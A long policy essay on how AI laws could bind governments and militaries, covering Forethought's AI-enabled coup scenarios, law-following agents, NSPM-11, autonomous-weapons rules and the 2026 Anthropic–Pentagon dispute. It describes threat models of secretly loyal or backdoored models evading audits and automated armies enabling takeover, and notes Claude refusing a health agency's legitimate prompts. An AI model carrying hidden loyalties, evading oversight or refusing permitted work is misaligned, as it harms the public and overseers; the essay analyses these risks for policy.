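American states may also find it easier to bind their own agencies than to bind companies. A White House policy framework from 2026 would override many state AI laws. Lowenstein Sandler's *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* (2026) lists SB 53 among the laws at risk, but notes that the framework would not override state laws on the state's own use of AI.

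### Powers that only governments have

The argument for heavier duties on governments is that rulers need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, while AI systems that replaced them might obey. When South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, several military commanders refused orders, and Forethought thinks this probably prevented something worse.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways a few people, or even one, could use AI to seize control of a country. They assume AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, capabilities they considered far beyond those of the systems of April 2025.

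The most direct route is AI that is openly loyal to one leader. For example, an army could replace soldiers with AI to save money or keep up with a rival. The head of state, who already commands the armed forces, insists that the systems follow his orders. The designers train them to obey both the law and the leader but don't specify which takes priority, and a crisis cuts the testing short. If the leader later gives an unlawful order, he doesn't need to persuade any soldiers to carry it out.

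Automating part of the army could be enough for a coup. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units didn't intervene. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains this using Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers rarely want to fight their own side, so they tend to join whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have won. A small force that obeys without hesitation could make that announcement believable.

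Secret loyalties usually begin inside an AI company. An executive replaces the company's researchers with AI that openly obeys him, and orders it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next. Eventually the military buys systems that these models designed. It tests them and finds nothing, because the company is better at hiding a loyalty than the auditors are at detecting one. The systems behave normally until the executive tells them to act. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them, although in 2025 Davidson and his co-authors considered such deception basic and easy to discover.

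The remaining route is **exclusive access**. Rising costs, faster progress or a government merger could leave only one or two projects at the frontier, and their leaders could keep the strongest models for themselves on security grounds. They could then use those models to hack the military's systems, design weapons in secret, or outmanoeuvre opponents in elections and courts, even if the military itself used no AI.

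Governments already restrict who may use AI models. In June 2026 the US government banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a decision that the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls chaotic. The ban shows that a government can quickly restrict who has access to a model, although banning foreigners is very different from reserving a model for a handful of officials.

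Companies are the most likely source of secret loyalties, and either a company or a government could end up with exclusive access. The coup report therefore supports binding both. Its case for heavier duties on the state depends on the state's control of armed force. Even if the plotter is a company executive, the army's rules on buying and commanding AI may be the last chance to stop him.

Forethought's coup report recommends that governments require developers to audit models for secret loyalties, secure them against their own executives and share information about what they can do. It also proposes rules for governments themselves:

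- Government AI should not serve the interests of a party.
- No one person should control enough military AI to stage a coup.
- The military should use AI from several independent projects.
- Legislators from all major parties should know what the strongest models can do.
- A government should not merge frontier development into a single project unless it must do so to reduce other risks.

The report also suggests, more tentatively, barring fully autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and giving such weapons an off-switch that doesn't depend on a neural network behaving as intended. Laws aimed at companies, such as SB 53, contain almost no similar rules because they regulate how a developer handles a model and have no reason to cover military command.

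Forethought has since proposed attaching such rules on government AI to the annual US defence and intelligence bills, because Congress has to pass these and passes few others. The rules could limit how many autonomous weapons one person commands, require several people to approve the weapons' use, or restrict where they can operate. Agencies could have to log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records. Software could automatically report suspicious behaviour to a court or congressional committee, and national security staff could have a protected way to take concerns to Congress.

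These proposals take advantage of the detailed records that AI agents leave, which human bureaucracies lack. The records often include written reasoning, and other AI systems can search them for misconduct. This could make an automated agency easier to audit than a human one, provided that the written reasoning reflects what the agents are doing and somebody outside the agency can read it.

### How much weight a forecast can bear

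Nobody has staged a coup like the ones Davidson and his co-authors describe. They count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but Davidson acknowledges on the AXRP podcast that military coups are very rare in mature democracies. He is more worried about elected leaders who gradually remove the checks on their power, as in Venezuela and Hungary.

Davidson answers that the record comes from a world in which rulers needed other people. He mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because discontent was so widespread. If AI could do the work of the people who withdrew their cooperation, their discontent would matter much less.

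This is a good reason not to rely on the historical record, but it doesn't show how likely an AI-enabled coup is. For a coup through a loyal army, for example, the military must hand over a great deal of force to AI, the designers must get the chain of command wrong, the testers must miss the mistake, and a leader must be willing to exploit it. Each step is plausible, but nobody has good evidence on how likely all four are to happen together.

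Some rules may be worth having even if the forecast is wrong. Logs, whistleblower channels and independent auditors are fairly cheap and would also catch ordinary abuses, such as an official searching a surveillance database for a former partner. Buying from several suppliers costs more, and the best model may come from only one of them. Refusing to centralise frontier development could have even greater drawbacks. The coup report accepts that a single project might guard its model weights better and reduce the pressure to race. The case for these last two measures depends much more on the forecast.

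A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup might cancel the rules first. Forethought's coup report concedes this, but argues that a leader cannot remove some safeguards without other people's consent, and that many would-be autocrats act only when they see an easy chance. This argument is stronger for a statute than for an internal directive, which a president can withdraw alone.

### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

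If human refusal is an important check, one response is to build AI systems that refuse too. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The paper contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it might get its boss into trouble.

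They give the example of a prisoner who needs daily medicine to keep his sight. The warden, angry at something the prisoner said, forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue the warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. But if the warden is an AI agent, it is not a "person" he can sue. The medical staff are not liable because the agent deceived them, and the state has immunity in this example, so the prisoner has no remedy.

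A legislature could fix part of this by letting people sue the government for what its AI agents do, which O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest. They don't think lawsuits are enough, because an agent's illegal behaviour may be hard to detect and immunity protects governments from many claims. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants disagreed about whether liability would control companies' agents, but few disputed that it would deter a government's AI agents less than its human ones.

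O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore test agents before giving them power. An agent that failed to reach a minimum score for following the law could not take certain government jobs, much as a criminal conviction can keep a person out of the FBI. In a shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) stress that the agent must obey the law even when instructed not to. Congress could enforce the rule by requiring agencies to run agents only on chips that reject uncertified agents.

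They are much less sure about requiring similar approval for private agents, because that could restrict innovation and personal liberty. Their proposal therefore puts heavier duties on the state, reversing the pattern of SB 53.

A simpler safeguard would be to keep AI agents out of sensitive government work. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on when that would be right, but they doubt it should be the general rule. AI agents in government could improve public services, and a state may need trusted AI to monitor the AI that companies build.

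### Who decides what an agent refuses

An agent that refuses orders gives power to whoever trained it, because they choose which laws it follows, how it interprets them and how sure it must be before it refuses. If a company makes those choices, its staff could in effect veto an elected government's decisions. If the executive trains the agent, it can train the refusals out.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that law is a more legitimate limit than the developer's own values. They cite Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced racially diverse pictures when users asked for German soldiers from 1943, after Google had tried to make its images more varied. Many people resented a company's values overriding their requests. By contrast, elected legislators make the law, the law is public, and courts settle disputes about it.

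This answers only part of the objection. Everyone may accept that the constitution binds the president and still disagree about whether it forbids a particular order. An agent might have to decide in seconds, long before any court could rule. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having agents predict what a court would decide, but acknowledge that courts are unlikely ever to rule on some legal limits on the executive. These limits often concern war and intelligence, where an agent's refusal might matter most. If the agent relied on the government's own lawyers instead, the government could authorise its own actions.

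Workshop participants also asked whether an agent should follow the text of a law or its purpose. They noted that people tend to dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, so an agent that never bent a rule might be intolerable in some jobs.

One way to limit the trainer's power is to let an AI agent refuse an order but not act against the person who gave it. A human could still carry out the order. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion that military AI could stay out of ambiguous constitutional crises and leave them to human soldiers. But Davidson points out on AXRP that if a tenth of an automated army were secretly loyal to a plotter and the rest did nothing in a crisis, that tenth might be enough for the plotter to succeed. A rule of standing aside favours whoever acts first, and it is much safer while most soldiers are still human.

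Dividing the work would also help. A legislature could decide which laws matter most, such as those against killing civilians or suspending elections, and several companies could train the agents. Independent testers could check how the agents respond to difficult orders. The trainer would keep some influence over borderline cases, but it would be harder for a company to hide a rule of its own or for a president to remove one quietly. Clear cases would probably be easier, and most orders in the coup report's scenarios are clearly illegal.

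### Applying the duties to a state-run project

Suppose a national government brings the leading companies' researchers and computers into one laboratory, trains the world's most capable model and runs it on a classified network. If the national legislature wanted to bind the laboratory, immunity from state law would not be an obstacle. Most of the duties in laws written for companies could apply to the laboratory, but some would need a different form.

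| Duty on companies | Form it could take for the state project |
|---|---|
| Test for dangerous capabilities | The same tests, with cleared auditors from outside the project |
| Secure the weights | The same security, including against the project's own leaders |
| Report serious incidents | The same deadlines, but a closed channel |
| Protect whistleblowers | The same protection, with a route to cleared legislators |
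| Publish a safety plan | A full plan for auditors and legislators, and at most a redacted public version |
| Pay fines, with duties that depend on revenue | No useful equivalent |

Weight security rules would need the least change to apply to governments. A model this capable would attract the best foreign spies. The coup report adds protection against insiders, such as requiring several people to approve access to an unrestricted model. It also suggests recording a digital fingerprint of the weights after training, so auditors can later check that nobody has altered them. These measures would be useful in a company too.

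Tests for whether a model can escape control also apply to governments, since no government wants to lose control of its own model. Tests for weapons knowledge are harder to apply. A company that finds its model can help design a nuclear weapon has a problem to fix, but a weapons laboratory may have built its model for that purpose. The laboratory can still have a duty to measure this ability and control who uses it, though not always to remove it.

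Closed testing is possible, and the US government already has a version of it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (2026), the June 2026 executive order established a classified benchmark for advanced models. The government could run it on its own models as well as on those that companies volunteer. But the tests would not be independent if the executive branch ran the project, wrote the benchmark and graded the results.

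In Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, Patel and Toomey propose an outside auditor modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes and can see classified documents. The auditor could examine AI models, training data and test results, and agencies would have to tell it about every national security AI system, including planned ones. It could recommend that an agency stop using a system.

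The existing board is far too small to oversee a frontier laboratory. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, only one of whom it identified as a technologist, and its budget that year was $12.3 million. PolicyRisk's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* notes that the board has repeatedly lacked enough members to operate and that the Trump administration targeted it in 2025. An auditor of the state project would need many more engineers, and probably the power to delay a deployment as well as advise against it.

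Incident reports could go to the same auditor. If an incident revealed a fault that commercial models might share, the auditor could send other developers a warning that left out where the fault appeared and what the model was doing.

It makes little sense to require a government project to publish the same kind of safety plan as a company. Customers and investors can use a company's plan to compare it with its rivals, but a government project may have no customers or investors. Publishing a full plan could also show foreign spies which weaknesses the project had found. The government should still have to write a plan, because auditors need something to check the project against. Forethought's coup report proposes sharing such information with legislators and publishing redacted versions where possible.

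Fines and revenue thresholds make even less sense for a publicly funded project. A legislature could instead use computing power or measured abilities to decide when the duties begin, and withhold the next year's funding until auditors confirm that the project has met them.

People who want equal duties could accept this arrangement. Those who want stricter ones would add rules on who may command the model, logs of what officials ask it to do, and tests of whether it refuses unlawful orders. They would also question whether the project should exist, because it would put the strongest model and the armed forces under one executive.

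Strict security could make exclusive access more likely. Limiting access to the weights reduces the number of people who could steal them, but also the number who know what the model can do. The coup report proposes keeping the weights under tight control while letting auditors, legislators and others use the model under supervision. Each additional user might leak something, and legislators would have to decide how much of that risk to accept.

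## The case for separate rules for defence and intelligence

A laboratory on a classified network could carry out most of the duties that companies owe, if a legislature adapted them. But many people who work in defence argue that armies and intelligence agencies should be exempt from AI laws written for companies and should instead have rules written for their own work. The EU, South Korea and the Council of Europe have all accepted some version of this argument by exempting defence from their AI rules.

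### Why company duties may not fit an army

Armies already face laws and checks unlike anything an insurer goes through when it adopts a new claims model. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, and attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, whatever weapon a soldier uses. Most countries belong to a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires them to check that a new weapon is legal before they adopt it. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons anyway. Officers answer for the people they command, courts-martial can try those who break the rules, and major American weapons must go through realistic operational tests before full production.

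Cheverton (2025) says in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, an Atlantic Council think tank paper, that the law of armed conflict, not domestic legislation, covers the AI that armed forces use in operations. This goes too far as a description of American law, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for the armed forces. Congress has used that power for courts-martial and weapons testing, among much else.

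Another argument is that weapons are meant to cause harm, so a general duty to reduce harm makes little sense for them. A military rule has to address unintended harm specifically. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), a bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026, does this with the term "unintended engagement". The term covers force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war allows. Engineers can test a weapon for unintended engagements without requiring it to be harmless.

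Secrecy is another reason for separate rules. Suppose an army searches intercepted messages with a model that confuses people whose names have several spellings. If the army published this fault, the people it was looking for could exploit it by spelling their names differently. Telling a civilian regulator privately would be safer, but most regulators have few staff with security clearances, and each newly cleared official is another person a foreign intelligence service could recruit.

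These arguments justify some exemptions much better than others. The laws of war govern armed conflict, so they have little to do with an intelligence agency that searches messages in peacetime. They also don't cover how to guard model weights or check the software in a Pentagon personnel office. The need for secrecy is a strong reason not to publish a system's faults, but a weak reason to withhold them from an inspector with security clearance.

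The armed forces' testing is also less reassuring for AI than supporters of separate rules suggest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that the Pentagon needed to update its testing policies. In October 2026 the GAO reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, asking one official about each. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use.

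Ten projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, so the missing plans may still be written. The staffing shortage is harder to excuse. The division that teaches the tenets had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. The office that runs operational tests may also shrink. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

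### Why a carve-out separates less than it promises

Cheverton accepts that defence needs its own rules for operations, but warns that the defence community "cannot afford to think itself special". Civil rules already affect soldiers through the commercial models that armies buy.

Limits on police surveillance may shrink the market for products that intelligence agencies also buy, and so raise the price of each copy. A court could interpret a civil law in a way that makes a defence ministry or its contractor liable for activities outside military operations. A register that excludes military systems might still list a commercial model used in one, and Cheverton worries about what hostile states could do with that information.

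PrimerAI, which sells AI software to defence and intelligence customers, sponsored the paper, so the paper's emphasis on the costs of civil regulation is unsurprising. Several of its recommendations nevertheless favour common rules. Cheverton wants defence to follow civil technical standards as far as possible and to adopt civil risk assessment tools, because building separate ones wastes money. Common safety methods matter even more where military and civilian aircraft share airspace.

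So the case for separate rules is much stronger for the decision to fire a weapon than for the model inside it. Cheverton also wants defence officials to take a larger part in debates about civil regulation. That would be reasonable if they expected the resulting rules to apply to them. It is harder to justify where their own systems are exempt, because they could weaken rules that protect other people while having no obligations under them.

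### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

American presidents of both parties have preferred separate rules for national security AI, though not the same ones. President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024, with a framework that told agencies what they could do. President Trump replaced it on June 5, 2026 with the *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which has four "pillars":

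- **Adoption.** Agencies should get the most advanced models to their staff without delay and remove unnecessary barriers.
- **Adaptation.** They should use commercial or open-source technology where they can, and build their own where security or the mission demands it.
- **Assurance.** The systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and no supplier may be able to switch them off.
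- **Accountability.** Commanders and agency heads answer for keeping the use of AI within the law.

The table compares the two memorandums as they bear on safety.

| | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | A specific list, such as tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, or taking humans out of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, and unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
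| Uses that need extra care | A list of "high-impact" uses, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist | No list |
| Safeguards | Minimum practices for those uses, including a risk assessment, realistic tests, trained operators and monitoring | General testing and security requirements, with details left to later policies |
| Exceptions | An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice in writing for up to a year | None for safety practices; agencies may delay ending contracts with companies that defy the policy |
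| Can outsiders enforce it? | No | No |

NSM-25 shows that a separate regime can be fairly demanding. Its framework required security agencies to adopt several safeguards that Patel and Toomey had asked for the year before, such as testing in real conditions. It also had obvious gaps, since agencies judged their own compliance and their own officials granted waivers.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects mainly to the loss of this detail. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC complains that NSPM-11 calls on agencies to respect constitutional rights without explaining how. It also criticises the phrase "American citizens" in the passages on privacy, because constitutional protections extend to noncitizens in the United States. This second complaint is weaker, because the memorandum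 also invokes the Constitution's protections without limiting them to citizens, and no president could remove those protections by memorandum. The first complaint is harder to answer, because an analyst unsure whether a particular kind of profiling was allowed could once check a list, and now has to work out what "unlawful" covers.

Two former government officials at the Council on Foreign Relations are more favourable. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, who worked on the Pentagon's AI policy under Biden, finds more continuity than change between the two memorandums. Both make people in the chain of command responsible for what AI does, which experts of both parties have long recommended. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, describes the approach as "assured intelligence". By his account,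 the government can't build frontier models itself, so it buys them quickly while developing the means to test, monitor and disconnect them. By contrast, *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first.

Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different parts of the policy. Horowitz is right that it kept the principle of human responsibility, and EPIC is right that it dropped the list of forbidden and high-impact uses. Nguyen's reading depends on work that agencies still had to do. For example, Nguyen expects independent evaluation, but NSPM-11 never requires the testers to be independent of the agency that wants the system. Horowitz also cautions that a framework based on human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect checks on their power, and that many people doubt this White House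 does.

Section 7(c) of NSPM-11 and a similar clause in the Genesis Mission order deny outsiders any right to enforce them, and NSM-25 had the same wording. Someone whom an agency wrongly labelled a terrorist could not have sued under Biden's framework either. That framework lasted less than twenty months.

### What steerable and controllable mean

NSPM-11 defines the qualities it requires of AI. A *reliable* system performs as required in given conditions, and a *robust* one keeps performing in other conditions, including ones its designers did not plan for. *Controllability* means that people can monitor what a system does and correct it. A drone that flew on after its operators recalled it would fail this requirement, as would a company's AI agent that kept running after someone tried to stop it. These three military definitions would suit a civilian law quite well.

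*Steerability* is trickier because its definition, the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives", leaves open whose objectives these are. An automated army that obeyed its leader ahead of the law would be perfectly steerable. Elsewhere, NSPM-11 requires systems to operate in accordance with the law and defines the chain of command as people who exercise authority to accomplish "a lawful objective". But it doesn't specify what a system should do when it receives an unlawful order. An agent that refused, as O'Keefe and colleagues propose, might meet the lawfulness requirement but fail the steerability requirement.

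A model could also be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable and still be very dangerous, for example if it dependably helped anyone with access to design a pathogen, exactly as instructed. Testing whether a system works as its operators wish does not replace testing what it could do for somebody else. A military laboratory needs both kinds of test, particularly if someone might steal the weights.

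NSPM-11 contains little about reporting failures. It defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term in its instructions. It does call for a policy on *national security systems* (computer systems used for intelligence, weapons, military command or classified work), and that policy must include reporting requirements. The White House wants the policy to match the guidance for civilian agencies as far as is "appropriate", so even an administration committed to separate rules evidently thinks some of the civilian rules are suitable for national security systems.

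### The overdue rules on autonomous weapons

The best-known American rule on military AI is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), no other country had published such a detailed policy on autonomous weapons when the Pentagon issued the first version in 2012. The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Unless an exemption applies, senior officials must review such a weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it.

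This is a real safety procedure with no equivalent in the state laws on frontier models, which let a company start training without anyone's approval. But it is looser than it may appear, because "appropriate" has no clear definition and, as Human Rights Watch notes, officials can waive some of the reviews. Horowitz told reporters when explaining the 2023 revision that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and does not cover science and technology research, Breaking Defense reported. A weapon can therefore be quite far along before anyone has to review it.

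*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, argues that people still read the directive as a rule about drones and missiles. But software increasingly makes the important choices in modern battles. It combines sensor feeds, picks targets and assigns them to whichever drone is nearest, so a review of the drone could miss how the target was chosen. CSIS would count any software that can select and engage targets without an operator as an autonomous weapon. The HALO Act would go further and regulate AI that merely recommends or ranks targets, even if a human then decides. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

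NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days, by September 3, 2026, and to review it every year after that. Three months past the deadline, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text presumably still applies. The policy for national security systems and a classified annex were due on the same day, and standard methods for testing AI were due by October 3. If nothing appears, an outsider can't easily tell whether the work is late, classified or abandoned, because the annex is secret, the memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish the policy, and the testing methods will become public only "where appropriate".

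Meanwhile the Pentagon has moved ahead with the weapons. On September 30 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by October 1, 2027. The memo deadlines that Vincent lists cover careers in robotics, legal authorities and the choice of a commander, but not the revised weapons directive. The officials who will write that directive work for Hegseth, who said in a January speech quoted by NPR that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

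### Different rules do not have to be revocable

People who argue that defence needs rules with different content often also argue that the executive should be free to withdraw those rules, and that nobody outside it should be able to enforce them. The arguments about weapons, secrecy and the laws of war support having different rules, but most of them have no bearing on who should be able to withdraw or enforce those rules.

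Military justice shows that the armed forces can have separate rules without the executive being free to cancel them. The US Uniform Code of Military Justice contains offences that don't exist in civilian life, such as desertion and disrespect towards a superior officer. But Congress enacted the code, the president can't repeal it, and a court of civilian judges hears appeals from the military courts.

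Congress could do the same for military AI. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would put the directive's review process into statute. The Arms Control Association reports that it would also require:

- ways for human operators to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
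- a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
- a ban on using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

The draft supports military use of AI and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Most of its text on AI came from a Democratic bill, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The HALO Act is stricter in places. It would hold a named commander accountable for every attack or type of attack, however much the AI had contributed, and would bar a drone that lost contact with its operators from picking new targets by itself. It also ties weapons design to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI "as in effect on January 1, 2025", so that the department could not loosen the legal requirement by rewriting the principles.

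These committee drafts counter the objection that only the executive can write rules that suit an army. They contain almost nothing from the laws on AI companies and, if enacted, would bind the Pentagon until Congress amended or repealed them. However, committee drafts often change before they become law, and some are never enacted.

A separate argument for keeping the rules revocable is that AI changes quickly and a directive is easier to amend than a statute. This is a fair argument for technical details such as test procedures, but a weaker one for basic principles. Under NSPM-11, the weapons directive is expected to need review once a year, which is how often Congress passes a defence bill. Congress could write the principles into that bill and leave the details to the Pentagon.

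A second argument is that the president commands the armed forces, and a statute dictating tactics might intrude on this power. The boundary is uncertain, and presidents have long fought Congress over it. Requiring a weapon to have certain capabilities before the army buys it seems well within Congress's power, because Congress already legislates on weapons testing and pays for the weapons. Its power to forbid the use of a particular drone in a particular battle is much more doubtful.

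The argument against letting outsiders enforce the rules is stronger. Lawsuits can expose secrets, judges know little about targeting, and a commander who fears being sued may hesitate at the wrong moment. American law already keeps most such cases out of court, because the statute that lets people sue the federal government for negligence excludes combat in wartime and injuries suffered abroad. But these objections to private lawsuits don't apply to a cleared inspector who reports to Congress, or to an incident repository that legislators can read.

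Several of the people most sympathetic to separate rules want Congress to write them. Nguyen, who defends NSPM-11's approach, wants legislators to enact its main elements, including the revised weapons directive once it exists, the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, and money for independent evaluation. Horowitz also wants Congress to pay close attention, though he notes growing concern that parts of the administration may not feel bound by the rules Congress sets.

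A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons can be set by presidential policy or by statute. Biden's framework required a human in decisions about using nuclear weapons, but that requirement lapsed with the framework, and NSPM-11 has no equivalent. The Senate committee's draft would impose a similar rule by statute, so a later president would have to persuade Congress to repeal it.

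## The case for limits imposed by the companies that supply governments

A president can withdraw a directive, and Congress has so far written few rules for military AI, so some people look to the companies that build the models to set limits. A supplier can refuse to sell a model for certain uses, or train it to decline them, without waiting for a legislature. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to hold the Pentagon to two such limits. Their dispute in 2026 is the best evidence so far of how much a supplier can achieve.

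### How a supplier can limit its customer

| Tool | How it works | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The buyer promises not to use the model for certain purposes | Both parties together, though either may be able to end the contract |
| Usage policy | The company lists forbidden uses, and the contract makes the list binding | The company, though a large buyer can negotiate its own version |
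| Training | The company trains the model to decline some requests | The company, when it trains a new version |
| Filters and monitoring | Separate software looks for harmful requests and may block them | Whoever runs the software |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), one of two main rulings in the dispute, describes how these tools worked for Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security customers. Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Monitoring software recorded risk scores for prompts but couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores or the prompts. If the military had broken the policy, the company would probably have found out only from a contractor or the press.

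A model's trained refusals don't depend on anyone monitoring its use. Some AI companies publish a "constitution" that describes how their models should behave. Lawfare, a website on national security law, explains that these documents affect what data a model is trained on and which behaviour is rewarded. A trained refusal still applies when the model runs on a classified network, and it remains after the contract ends unless somebody retrains or replaces the model. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that safeguards inside the model therefore seem to protect human rights better than negotiated terms do.

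But refusals trained into a model can make sense for the public and still obstruct an agency with a good reason to ask. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners worked out a fix. Training can also fail to prevent misuse, because mass surveillance might reach a model as thousands of small requests to match names or summarise phone records, each of which looks like ordinary police work.

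### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic obtained a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it reached an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, its terms with the Pentagon ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

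In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that legislators had written surveillance law without foreseeing what AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

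Two episodes made the Pentagon more suspicious. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic stated in December that officials would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. He took this as a claim to a role in approving operations. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with a contractor about the part its technology had played. Michael wrote that the company's questions raised doubts about whether it would disable its software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use.

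On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe products out of sensitive systems. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. This second threat treated Claude as essential, which is hard to reconcile with labeling it unsafe.

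Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. He accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The formal determination followed on March 3. A day later Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

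### What OpenAI and others accepted

On February 28 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the Pentagon could use the company's systems for "any lawful purpose". Until then OpenAI's federal contract had covered only unclassified work. The new agreement apparently included some technical safeguards, because Amodei dismissed its "safety layer" as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked. Amodei had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his assessment is hardly neutral.

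Google and xAI, which makes Grok, also supply GenAI.mil. Hegseth's January order applies to any contract for AI services, so both companies would presumably have to accept the same term in new contracts. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

### Two designations, two rulings

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts on March 9. The courts reached opposite results.

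| | California ruling, August 27 | Appeals ruling, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, by 2–1 |
| Statute | A defence purchasing law that grew out of concern in Congress in 2010 about attacks on military systems and networks | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
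| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Lawful because the matter was urgent, and harmless in any case |
| Result | The court set the designation aside | The designation stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. The evidence included the timing, Hegseth's remarks about the company's "arrogance", and a memo by Michael that treated the company's statements to the press as a reason to distrust it. Lin also held that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

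The government had first argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government did not dispute this. The government's lawyers then argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and she found no evidence that Anthropic planned any sabotage.

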